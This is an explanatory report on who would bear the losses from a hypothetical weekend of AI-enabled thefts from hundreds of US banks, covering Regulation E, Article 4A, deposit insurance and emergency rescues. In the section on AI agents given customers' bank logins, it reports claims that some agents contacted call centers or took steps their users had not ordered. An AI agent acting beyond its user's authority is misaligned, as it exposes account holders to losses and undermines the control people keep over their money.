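# Who would pay for a mass AI-enabled theft: Regulation E, deposit insurance, SIPC, cyber insurance and emergency rescues

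## The test case, and the order in which losses fall

When a thief takes money from an account in the United States, several separate bodies of law determine who bears the loss. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits what consumers can lose to unauthorized electronic transfers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law adopted by the states, allocates losses on wire and other business transfers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, up to a limit, when a bank fails. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) restores missing customer assets when a member brokerage fails. Many banks also buy private insurance against crime and cyberattacks. The federal government has no general duty to pay for a theft, but it has stepped in during past crises.

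Lawmakers and insurers built these arrangements for thefts and failures that come a few at a time. A bank treats ordinary fraud losses as a cost of business, and when a bank fails, the other banks cover its insured depositors through their premiums. It is much less clear what would happen if thieves hit several hundred banks in one weekend. AI has made such an attack more plausible, because the newest models find software flaws quickly and in bulk, and banks share a lot of software.

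### The test case

In the hypothetical test case, AI-enabled attackers spend a weekend exploiting software shared by several hundred small and mid-sized banks and several brokerages. The unrecovered loss is $100 billion: $60 billion from consumer bank accounts, $25 billion from business bank accounts and $15 billion from brokerage accounts. Two variants, with losses of $10 billion and $1 trillion, keep the same proportions. The three sizes are meant to show when each source of money would run out, and are not forecasts.

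"Unrecovered" money is what is still missing after banks and police have stopped, returned or seized what they can, so the attackers would have to take more than $100 billion to leave $100 billion unrecovered. The FBI seized $1.2 billion of the $6.3 billion that hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, according to Birchall's *The weaknesses that cost Binance $6.3 billion are already hitting Europe’s banks* (2026). At that rate of recovery, the theft would have to be about $123 billion. The FBI does better with ordinary payment fraud. Its recovery team froze about $679 million in 2025, a 58 percent success rate where it tried, according to a law firm's guide, Dilendorf's *Business Account Takeover*. The team probably could not keep that up if several hundred banks called on the same day.

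### What a bank owes, and what it has

A deposit is a debt. Someone who pays $1,000 into a checking account no longer owns those dollars. The bank owns them, and owes the customer $1,000 on demand. So a thief who empties the account has taken the bank's cash, and the legal question is whether the bank may now cross $1,000 off what it owes the customer. If it may, the customer has lost the money. If it may not, the bank has. (A brokerage account works differently: the customer owns the shares, and the firm holds them on the customer's behalf.)

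The test case is a small bank with $1 billion of assets, made up of $150 million in cash and $850 million in loans and bonds. It owes its depositors $900 million. The remaining $100 million is its capital, which belongs to the shareholders. Capital is the difference between the bank's assets and its debts, not a separate store of cash.

Now suppose thieves take $60 million and the bank has to bear the loss. Its assets fall to $940 million, its debt to depositors stays at $900 million, and its capital drops to $40 million. The shareholders absorb the whole loss and the depositors lose nothing. If the thieves had taken $120 million, the bank would have $880 million of assets against $900 million of debts. It would be insolvent, and somebody other than the shareholders would have to cover the $20 million shortfall.

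A bank can also fail while it is still solvent, meaning that its assets exceed its debts. This happens when it lacks liquidity, the cash to pay what it owes today. After the $60 million theft, the bank has $90 million in cash. If the news starts a bank run and customers ask for $150 million on Monday morning, the bank has to borrow, or sell loans quickly for less than they are worth. A markdown of 5 percent across its loans and bonds would cost $42.5 million, which is more than the capital it has left.

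### Who pays, in order

A stolen dollar starts as the customer's problem and moves along a line of payers.

| Who pays | Regime at this step | What moves the loss on |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Regulation E for consumers; Article 4A and the account agreement for businesses; brokerage rules and contracts for investors | A legal duty on the bank or brokerage to refund the customer |
| Bank or brokerage | Its own capital, under the regulators' capital rules | A valid insurance claim, or a loss larger than the capital |
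| Private insurer | The terms of cyber policies and bankers' bonds (crime insurance for banks) | An exclusion, or a loss above the policy's limit |
| Industry-funded insurance | FDIC deposit insurance; SIPC | Losses larger than the fund and what its members can pay |
| Taxpayer | Emergency powers and acts of Congress | Nothing: nobody stands behind the taxpayer |

Whether a loss passes beyond the account holder depends heavily on whose account it was. Regulation E usually doesn't protect companies. Under Article 4A, as Dilendorf explains, a business can bear the loss from a transfer it never authorized if the bank had a commercially reasonable security procedure, followed it and acted in good faith. The bank has to prove all of that. Otherwise, it must generally refund the money with interest.

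The private insurer reimburses the bank only after the bank has made its claim, so the bank needs enough cash to last until the insurer pays. The FDIC and SIPC pay when an institution fails and do not insure anyone against theft. A bank could lose half its capital to thieves at no cost to the FDIC. If a bank fails, depositors with balances above the insurance limit may have to share in the shortfall, which puts part of the loss back on customers.

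### Why it matters that the thefts come together

Insurance works because losses average out across many policyholders. A correlated theft, in which a common cause leads to thefts from many institutions at the same time, prevents this averaging.

Suppose 400 banks each face an independent 1 percent chance of a large theft in any year. On average, thieves would hit four banks a year (400 × 0.01), and a year with twelve or more thefts would come less than once in a thousand years.

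Suppose instead that all 400 banks run the same software, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that thieves find a flaw that lets them into every bank. The average is still four banks a year, but it now comes from ninety-nine years with no thefts and one weekend in which thieves rob all 400.

The test case takes $85 billion from bank accounts, or $212.5 million per bank if 400 banks share the loss evenly. With independent thefts, yearly losses average $850 million and stay below $2.6 billion in all but about one year in a thousand, so an insurer with $3 billion in reserve could cover them almost every year. With the shared flaw, yearly losses also average $850 million, so an insurer that priced the risk on averages alone would charge the same premium. But in a year when the $85 billion theft happened, the $3 billion reserve would cover only about 3.5% of the losses.

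Real banks fall between these two cases, because they patch at different speeds and some run systems that nobody else uses. But a flaw that reached only a quarter of the 400 would still mean 100 thefts at once, which would never happen in practice if the thefts were independent.

### What officials have warned about

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from public release because it could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure exposed, including the Federal Reserve's own payment systems. One of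 these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $4.6 trillion a working day. The test case's $100 billion would be about 2 percent of one day's traffic, but it would be enormous compared with the normal business of a few hundred small banks.

According to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*, the officials at the April meeting told banks to take Mythos seriously and to use it to look for weaknesses in their own defenses. On May 3, when a Fox News interviewer asked Bessent whether Americans need to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he said, "You should." This was an unusual warning from a Treasury secretary, though not a risk estimate.

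The most careful statement of the argument is *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, published in June by staff of the International Monetary Fund (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). They think the main danger is the scale of attacks rather than new kinds of attack. Attackers used to need expertise, time and coordination for each target, which kept most incidents isolated, and AI reduces the need for all three. Financial firms also rely on the same cloud services, operating systems and open-source code, so one flaw in a common component can affect many of them at once, which Adrian and colleagues call "correlated exposure". Defenders also have less time to react. The security firm CrowdStrike, which they cite, found that in 2025 intruders took 29 minutes on average to start moving from the first machine they had broken into to others on the network, 65 percent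 less than a year before.

Some American evidence supports the shared-software half of this. In a June letter to Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted a Federal Reserve staff paper on large banks' suppliers, which found that many critical cloud and cybersecurity services are "shared across nearly all major financial institutions". The test case instead involves small and mid-sized banks. Small banks seem likelier, if anything, to rent their core systems from a few vendors than to build their own.

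In an August letter, Andrew Bailey took the warning to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarized his view that cyber risk is the "most immediate concern" that frontier AI raises for finance. He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

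Adrian and colleagues, like Bailey, are chiefly concerned with disruption, such as payment systems going down, data becoming unusable and the public losing confidence. After an outage ends, the money is still there. Of the three, only Bessent was answering a question about thieves in people's accounts. The official warnings support the claim that one flaw could open many institutions at once, but they give little indication of how much money attackers could then move out and keep. The test case assumes an answer to that question.

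### What has happened so far

Nobody is known to have stolen anything near $100 billion. The largest theft on record is the $6.3 billion theft at Binance on October 29, 2026. Banerjee, Reggiori Wilkes and colleagues (2026), in *Where Binance's $6.3 billion breach ranks in crypto's biggest hacks and heists*, called it the biggest crypto heist ever, and Barker (2026), in *Binance hack*, called it the biggest heist of any kind in history. The previous crypto record that the FBI attributed to the same North Korean group was the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*. In November 2026, the security firm PeckShield counted only $268.8 million in crypto thefts across 64 attacks, according to iFynx's *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026).

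The test case is about sixteen times the size of the Binance theft, and even the $10 billion variant is more than one and a half times its size. The Binance theft also had a single victim and involved no shared flaw. The hackers got in by luring one of the company's engineers into fake job interviews. Binance said publicly that it had replenished about 98 percent of the amount, so the loss seems to have stopped with the firm itself, the second step in the line. The several hundred small banks in the test case could not replenish $85 billion.

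Thefts from banks have been far smaller. Days after the Binance theft, the French lender Crédit Mutuel Arkéa disclosed that hackers had taken about €100 million. Birchall reported that they got in through an outside service provider and used the bank's own account, and the bank told customers that their assets were unaffected. Attacks in South Korea have been closer to the test case in pattern, though not in size. In early October, AI-powered attacks hit seven financial firms there within days and exposed data on more than 67,000 people, Park reported in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). By the end of the month, the attacks had spread from banks to securities firms, insurers and crypto companies, according to ETNews' *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026).

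In the United States, the visible trouble has been outages. Customers of several of the largest banks had problems with online banking on November 16, and a Chase spokesperson blamed a technical bug and ruled out a cyberattack, according to Xinhua's *Service outages reported at major U.S. banks* (2026). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed the recent glitches to security patching in response to AI and told customers their money was safe, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

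The best measure of ordinary losses is the total that victims report to IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. For 2025 it was $20.877 billion, up 26 percent in a year, from more than a million complaints. The test case equals nearly five years of such losses in one weekend. The $10 billion variant equals about half a year, and the $1 trillion variant about 48 years. Many victims never file a complaint, so the true total is higher. The Consumer Federation of America puts it at $148.2 billion, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). If that is right, Americans already lose more each year than they would in the test case, and the banking system survives with little disruption.

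One reason is who bears those losses. Fraud accounted for 85 percent of the reported total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), and the largest category in IC3's figures is investment scams, at $8.6 billion. Victims of these scams have typically sent the money themselves and usually have no claim on their bank, so they bear the loss and bank capital is unaffected. In the test case no customer has sent any money, so much more of the loss would pass to the banks, beginning with the $60 billion from consumer accounts.

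## Regulation E: consumer bank accounts and the reporting deadlines

Regulation E would push most of the $60 billion stolen from consumer accounts onto the banks, and much of it within about two weeks. The rule limits the customer's loss and sets deadlines for the bank to put the money back. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the rule under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978.

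The usual defense of this arrangement is that it makes banks careful. In *No, the FDIC Doesn't Insure Your Bank Account Against Cybercrime* (2016), Knake argued that if regulators gave banks a long list of security requirements, the banks would focus on compliance. A bank that has to refund every fraudulent transfer can decide for itself how much to spend on security and how much fraud to accept. That works well for ordinary fraud but less well when several hundred banks rent the same software, because a small bank can do very little about a flaw in its vendor's code and still owes the refunds.

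### What counts as unauthorized

The *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (1978) defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code, unless the consumer has since told the bank to stop honoring it. It also excludes fraud by the consumer and mistakes by the bank, though the bank must still correct its mistakes as "incorrect" transfers.

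Thefts through the bank's software easily meet this definition, since the customers took no part and handed nothing over. Under the Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, consumers have no liability for fraudulent transfers by a bank's employee, and a hacker inside the bank's systems is in much the same position. If the thieves had emptied the bank's own account instead, as they did at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, no customer's balance would have changed, so nobody would need Regulation E. The act also excludes most wire transfers, so any of the $60 billion that left by wire would fall under Article 4A.

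### What the customer can lose

*§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets the limits on a customer's liability. They depend on how quickly the customer notifies the bank and whether the thief used an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means the customer can use to start transfers.

| How the thief got in | When the customer reports | Most the customer can lose |
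|---|---|---|
| With a lost or stolen card or code | Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
| With a lost or stolen card or code | Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement | $500 |
| With a lost or stolen card or code | After the 60 days | Up to $500, plus whatever goes between the end of the 60 days and the report |
| Without a card or code | Within 60 days after the bank sends the statement | Nothing |
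| Without a card or code | After the 60 days | Whatever goes between the end of the 60 days and the report |

The $500 figure is a ceiling, and the amount owed by a customer who reports late depends on how much the thief took before and after the reporting deadline. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, gives an example in which a thief steals a card on Monday and the customer knows at once but reports it on Friday, missing the Wednesday deadline. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer owes $500 ($50 from Tuesday and $450 from Thursday). If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer owes $150, because a report by Wednesday could have prevented only Thursday's theft.

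The 60 days start when the bank sends the statement, whether or not the customer opens it. There is no dollar limit on what the customer can lose to theft after the 60 days, but the bank has to prove that a report within that period would have prevented the later theft.

The $50 and $500 tiers don't apply when nobody lost a card or code and the thieves came in through the bank's own systems. A customer who reports such a theft within 60 days owes nothing. Some banks might still argue that thieves who copied passwords from a server had stolen an access device. Even if that argument succeeded, no customer would owe more than $50, because the weekend theft would be over before two business days could pass. If the average victim lost $5,000, there would be 12 million victims, and $50 from each would come to $600 million, or 1 percent of the $60 billion.

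Several other provisions favor the customer. A bank can't charge the customer anything unless it has already explained the liability rules and given a number to call. A careless customer, such as one who writes the PIN on the card, has the same limits as everybody else. A contract can lower the customer's liability but can't raise it. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, notes that the card networks typically promise zero liability on debit cards, and that a bank that writes this promise into its account agreement has to honor it.

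The bank must also extend the reporting periods when "extenuating circumstances" delayed the customer. The commentary gives extended travel and hospitalization as examples, but other circumstances can qualify, so a customer whom the bank had locked out of online banking for a month would also have a decent argument.

### An example over 90 days

Suppose thieves take $3,000 from an account without using the customer's card or password. On day 20, the bank sends a statement showing the theft. The thieves take another $4,000 on day 85, and the customer, who hasn't been reading the statements, calls the bank on day 90.

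The 60 days ended on day 80. The $4,000 was stolen after that and before the call, so the customer can be liable for it if the bank proves that it would have blocked the account after an earlier report. The $3,000 was stolen long before day 80, and the customer owes none of it. If the thieves had used a stolen card, the customer might owe $50 of the $3,000, or at most $500 if the customer knew the card was missing and didn't report it.

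The answer changes if the $3,000 was stolen in a mass theft that the bank already knew about. Under the rule, a bank may count as notified once it has good reason to believe that someone has made, or may make, an unauthorized transfer from the account. That would probably happen within days of the weekend theft. The $4,000 would then have been stolen after notice, and the bank would bear the whole $7,000. So the 60-day deadline, the Regulation E rule that can hurt an individual customer most, would shift very little of the test-case loss back to consumers.

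### The bank's deadlines

Section 1005.6 divides the loss between the customer and the bank, and section 1005.11 sets how fast the bank must act. The steps below come from the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*.

1. The customer reports the error, by phone or in writing, no later than 60 days after the bank sent the statement that first shows it. The bank must start investigating promptly. It may ask for written confirmation within ten business days.
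2. The bank has ten business days to decide whether there was an error. If there was, it must correct it within one business day of deciding. It has three business days to tell the customer the result.
3. A bank that needs longer can take up to 45 days from the report, but only if it puts the disputed amount back in the account within the original ten business days. This is provisional credit. The customer has full use of the money while the investigation continues. The bank can hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes the transfer was unauthorized and has met the conditions for charging the customer.
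4. If the bank finds no error, it sends a written explanation and may take the credit back. It has to warn the customer, and for five business days it must keep honoring the checks and preauthorized payments that the credit would have covered.

Banks get more time for some transfers. The ten business days become 20 if the theft happened within 30 days of the first deposit into a new account. The 45 days become 90 for new accounts, debit card purchases and transfers started outside the United States. Banks would probably get the 90 days if the thieves worked from abroad, but they would still have to provide the credit within ten business days.

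These deadlines apply only after a customer reports an error. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* excludes errors that the bank discovers and corrects itself. A bank that knows thieves have robbed all its customers can't hold them liable for later thefts, but it has no ten-day deadline for customers who haven't yet reported a theft.

A late report also frees the bank from the error-resolution deadlines, even for money it still owes. In the 90-day example, the customer reported the $3,000 theft on day 90, ten days too late for the error procedures. The bank still owes the $3,000 because section 1005.6 gives it no ground for charging the customer, but it has no fixed deadline for paying. The customer reported the $4,000 theft on time because it had only just happened, so the bank must decide that claim within ten business days or credit the money provisionally,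 even though this is the part the customer may end up losing.

### The $60 billion in two weeks

If a customer calls on the Monday after the theft, the bank must either give a final answer or credit the money by the Monday two weeks later. If all 12 million affected customers called that day and the banks held back $50 from each, the credits would total $59.4 billion. The consumer share is $6 billion in the $10 billion variant and $600 billion in the $1 trillion variant.

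Spread evenly over 400 banks, the $60 billion comes to $150 million each. But a provisional credit uses none of a bank's cash until customers withdraw it. The $1 billion bank described earlier had $90 million in cash left after thieves took $60 million, and it would still have $90 million just after crediting the $60 million back to customers' accounts. People whose accounts were empty two weeks ago seem likelier than most to withdraw the money, though. If they took out half, the bank's cash would fall to $60 million. The FDIC would have to deal with any bank that couldn't cover such withdrawals.

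Banks would find it very hard to handle the claims if each one needed its own investigation. Twelve million claims over 400 banks is 30,000 per bank. At one hour per claim, a bank would need 375 people working full-time for ten business days, and many small banks don't employ that many people.

Banks probably wouldn't investigate each claim separately. Twelve million thefts with one cause should be easier to investigate than 12 million unrelated frauds, because they would share a pattern. If a bank's records are sound, its staff can search for every transfer that fits the pattern and refund them together. The commentary allows a bank to make a final correction without investigating, as long as it credits the amount the customer claims. The bank could also credit everyone provisionally and use the 45 or 90 days to check.

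The problem gets much worse if the bank's records are in doubt. Attackers who can move money might also have altered the logs, and then the bank couldn't tell stolen transfers from ordinary ones such as rent payments. The act puts the burden of proof on the bank, so a bank that can't prove a customer authorized a transfer has to treat it as unauthorized. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* adds that a bank can't deny a claim without a reasonable investigation. The provisional credit is also based on the amount the customer alleges, which encourages mistaken claims and some false ones. Those claims would add $600 million for every 1 percent of the real total.

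The commentary lists records a bank might review, such as the account's history, the payee's location and information held by the bank's outside service providers. In the test case, the outside provider may be the company whose software failed. Several hundred banks would then be asking it for the same evidence in the same fortnight, while it was trying to repair the flaw.

A bank doesn't have to give provisional credit if it asks for written confirmation and the customer doesn't send it within ten business days. If a fifth of the victims missed that deadline, the credits due in the first wave would fall by about $12 billion. The banks would still have to finish the investigations and refund those customers later.

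### Possible ways out for the banks

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act's section on system malfunctions protects the customer. If a malfunction stops a payment to somebody who has agreed to take electronic payment, the customer's obligation is suspended until the system works again. For example, a tenant whose bank is down isn't in default on the rent, unless the landlord has asked in writing for another form of payment. The section doesn't let banks delay refunds of stolen money.

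Another section excuses banks for acts of God and other circumstances beyond their control. It applies only when a bank failed to make a payment its customer had ordered or failed to credit a deposit, and the bank must show that it took reasonable care. This could excuse a bank for the mortgage payments that bounced after the weekend theft, but not for the theft itself.

A bank that simply missed the deadlines could plead a "bona fide error", an unintentional failure despite reasonable procedures. A bank that had a sensible plan for handling claims but was overwhelmed by 30,000 of them would have some chance of succeeding. If the defense succeeded, the bank would avoid damages for being late but would still owe its customers their deposits.

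A customer who sues alone can recover any actual loss, an additional $100 to $1,000, and legal fees. In a class action, the additional damages can't total more than $500,000 or 1 percent of the bank's net worth, whichever is less. For the $1 billion bank, with capital of $100 million, the cap is $500,000, or $400,000 if a court measured net worth after the $60 million theft. Across 400 banks, the additional damages would total at most $200 million. If all 12 million victims sued individually, they would total between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. A bank that was short of cash might decide to miss the deadline because the capped damages would cost it less than borrowing.

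That would be a mistake, because the cap doesn't cover actual damages, which a court can triple if the bank missed the ten-day credit and had no reasonable basis for believing that the account was correct. A bank that knew thieves had robbed it would have no such basis. If courts counted the stolen money itself as damage, banks could owe $180 billion on $60 billion in losses. No bank in the test case could pay its share of that, so the threat would mostly deter banks that could afford the credits from stalling.

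The act gives the government no general power to suspend the deadlines in an emergency. The CFPB can make exceptions for a class of transfers, and it must relax the requirements for small institutions that face an "undue compliance burden". Either change requires a regulation that fits the purpose of the act, which is mainly consumer rights, and the CFPB must first consult other agencies and prepare an economic analysis. Even a rushed regulation would be difficult to finish in ten business days. An official interpretation would be quicker, and the act protects banks that follow one in good faith, but a court might reject an interpretation that contradicted the text.

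The definition of a business day offers a better loophole. It is a day when the bank's offices are open to the public for substantially all of their business, so if the authorities ordered the banks to close, the ten-business-day period would stop running. The 45-day period would continue because it counts calendar days. A bank could try to get the same result by closing voluntarily for a week, but it would risk starting a run.

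### How actively the CFPB enforces the rule

The CFPB's survival has been in doubt for much of the past two years. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting director in 2025, tried to dismiss 90 percent of the staff and refused to ask for new funding (Reiter, 2026, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s curious resurgence*). An appeals court blocked a later plan to cut the workforce by about two-thirds (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*). In September a federal judge became the third to find the attempt to halt the agency's funding unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

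By July 2026 the agency was partly back at work. Reiter described closer supervision of small institutions serving low-income communities and a rule making it harder for immigrants to get loans, neither of which has much to do with stolen deposits. That month Vought told a House panel that the agency shouldn't "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*. In September the Senate Banking Committee voted along party lines to advance Brian Johnson, the nominee to replace him, according to Williams (2026), *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*. In *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026), dated December 7, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging senators to confirm him.

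In March 2025, under new leadership, the agency dropped its largest recent case under Regulation E. It had sued the company that runs the payment network Zelle and three of the banks behind it, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, in December 2024. The agency claimed that customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years and that the banks had failed to investigate error reports properly, according to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review*.

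The CFPB's condition matters less for enforcing Regulation E in the test case than for interpreting it. The ordinary bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) check and enforce compliance at banks with assets of $10 billion or less, which would include most of the banks in the test case. Customers can sue without anybody's permission, and states have been expanding their own enforcement, according to *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak 2026). But the CFPB is the agency that would have to issue an interpretation during the crisis, and that could settle who pays when customers unwittingly take part in the theft.

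### Customers who send the money themselves

Scam victims usually have no claim against their bank because they started the transfer themselves, which makes it authorized however convincing the lie was. In *Statement for the Record*, Rust (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that payments to scammers through apps, wires and digital assets count as authorized, and that providers who refund victims do so by choice, not because the law requires it.

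The rules are more generous to customers whom a thief tricks into revealing a password or passcode. In guidance from 2021, the CFPB took the position that these customers haven't "furnished" access in the sense of the act, so the thief's transfer is unauthorized and the bank must refund it. The Oklahoma Bankers Association (2022) told its members that the December 2021 guidance on person-to-person payments was "not favorable for banks". A customer who reads a passcode to a fake bank employee has a claim if the thief then makes the transfer, but not if the thief persuades the customer to make it.

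Banks argue that they can't be expected to overrule a customer who has logged in properly and ordered a payment, and that guaranteed refunds would attract false claims. Consumer groups answer that banks designed these fast payment systems and hold the accounts that receive the stolen money. They have backed a bill, first introduced in 2024 as the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, that would make banks refund customers who were tricked into sending payments, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost.

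Both sides have a point about incentives, but in a mass theft the existing line has a large effect on who pays. If AI-enabled thieves took the $60 billion by breaking into bank software, the banks would bear nearly all of the loss. If they instead used millions of convincing phone calls to get victims to send the money themselves, the victims would bear nearly all of it and no bank would fail as a result.

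### Passwords given to AI agents

Some people now give their bank logins to AI agents, programs that act for a user, for example by paying bills or shopping. This has opened a newer version of the dispute. In October 2026, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported that major banks were finding such agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customers had let them in, against the banks' guidelines. Some agents had contacted call centers or seemed to take steps their users hadn't ordered. These claims come from unnamed people at or near the banks, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

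Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and one executive told Mills that it was hard to distinguish an authorized agent from one that had broken in. In June, American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reported that Chris Ward, the head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish them from Ward.

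The banks have responded by restricting agents and rewriting their terms. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, and Bank of America is limiting them until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Albu also noted a self-interested reason for caution, which is that the banks have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reported on November 23 that Wells Fargo's customers would be responsible from the next day for what their agents do in their accounts, including the agents' mistakes.

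The banks' legal argument is fairly strong. Under the Federal Reserve's older commentary, a customer who gives someone a card and the authority to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds that authority, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. An AI agent given a password is much like a relative given a debit card. If a court decided that software isn't a "person", the customer would still be liable, because the agent would be the customer's tool and the transfer would be the customer's own.

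Still, the banks' own lawyers don't treat the matter as settled. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned banks that agents could greatly increase what they owe under the rule. In Lande's example, an agent uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The customer might say that the purchase brought no benefit, or that the agent's maker got the card number by making a false promise about what the agent would do. The new terms of service don't resolve this dispute, because no contract can make a consumer pay more for an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows. The terms help the banks only if the transfer was authorized, which is the point in dispute.

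California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Financial services lawyers expect lawsuits that test how far existing consumer protection laws reach, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

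Customers would have their strongest case if thieves hijacked an agent that already held thousands of customers' passwords and used it to empty their accounts. The customers gave access to the agent, not to the thieves, so the CFPB's 2021 reasoning about tricked customers would seem to apply. A bank would reply that the customer broke its rules by sharing the password, but carelessness doesn't raise a customer's liability under Regulation E. It would probably take a court to settle this, and a ruling would take longer than ten business days. If a tenth of the consumer loss in the test case had gone through logins that customers gave to agents, banks would face $6 billion of disputed claims, with the burden of proof on them and the credits due in the meantime.

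## Business accounts: Article 4A and whether transfers can be reversed

Regulation E would not cover the $25 billion stolen from business accounts in the test case. It covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, which excludes the accounts of small firms, towns and charities, as well as a self-employed plumber's business account. These customers have no cap on losses, no right to provisional credit and no ten-day deadline that the bank must meet. Their rights come from Article 4A and an account agreement that the bank wrote.

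Lawyers drafted Article 4A in the 1980s with large commercial wires in mind. It applies the same test to a church with a volunteer treasurer as to a big company, though the church has very little ability to compare banks' security, bargain over terms or pay somebody to watch the account.

### How Article 4A allocates a loss

Article 4A covers payment orders, which are a customer's instructions to its bank to pay somebody. If the customer or its agent authorized the order, the customer bears the loss. If neither did, the bank must refund the customer unless it followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure in good faith. New York's version, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), also requires that the customer agreed to the procedure.

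A judge, not a jury, decides whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable. The judge must consider the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. Under a safe harbor for the bank, a weaker procedure also counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after turning down a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by it.

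A customer that loses on all of this has one more chance under *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the next section of the New York statute. It gets the money back if it proves that the thief wasn't someone it had trusted with its payments, and hadn't got into its systems or obtained the login from a source it controlled. Fault is irrelevant here, so a firm loses if thieves copied its password from its own laptop and wins if they copied it from the bank's server, regardless of how good its security was. A firm that gave its login to an AI agent would probably lose if thieves hijacked the agent, whereas a consumer in the same position would have a decent claim.

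Banks can't contract out of these rules, though their terms may imply that they can. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, which covers small businesses as well as consumers, binds customers to transfer requests made in their name, "whether or not authorized", if the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. But the clause applies only "to the fullest extent permitted by law", and Article 4A doesn't let an agreement change most of the test.

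### Time limits on the customer and the bank

Under New York's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* (2018), a customer that carelessly fails to report the theft within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment, loses the interest on its refund but not the refund itself. *Preclusion of Objection to Debit of Customer's Account* (2014) bars the claim altogether if the customer hasn't objected within a year of that notice. New York's highest court has held that a bank can't shorten the year by contract, according to the law firm Schlam Stone's blog.

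The bank has no deadline comparable to Regulation E's. It owes interest until it pays, but a small firm may not be able to wait. Most business account agreements also require arbitration, which usually gives the customer less access to the bank's records than a lawsuit would, according to Dilendorf. A customer that wins gets its money back with interest, but Article 4A's refund rule does not cover the harm from payroll it missed while waiting.

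### Three court decisions

In 2009 thieves made six withdrawals over seven days from the account of Patco, a construction company, after correctly answering its security questions. They took $588,851.26, of which the bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, according to Justia's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*. The bank's software had flagged every withdrawal as unusually risky, but the bank neither held the payments nor told Patco. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the bank's security procedures weren't commercially reasonable, even though its login technology met regulators' guidelines, according to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012). The court sent the case back to decide what Patco's own duties were, and the bank then settled.

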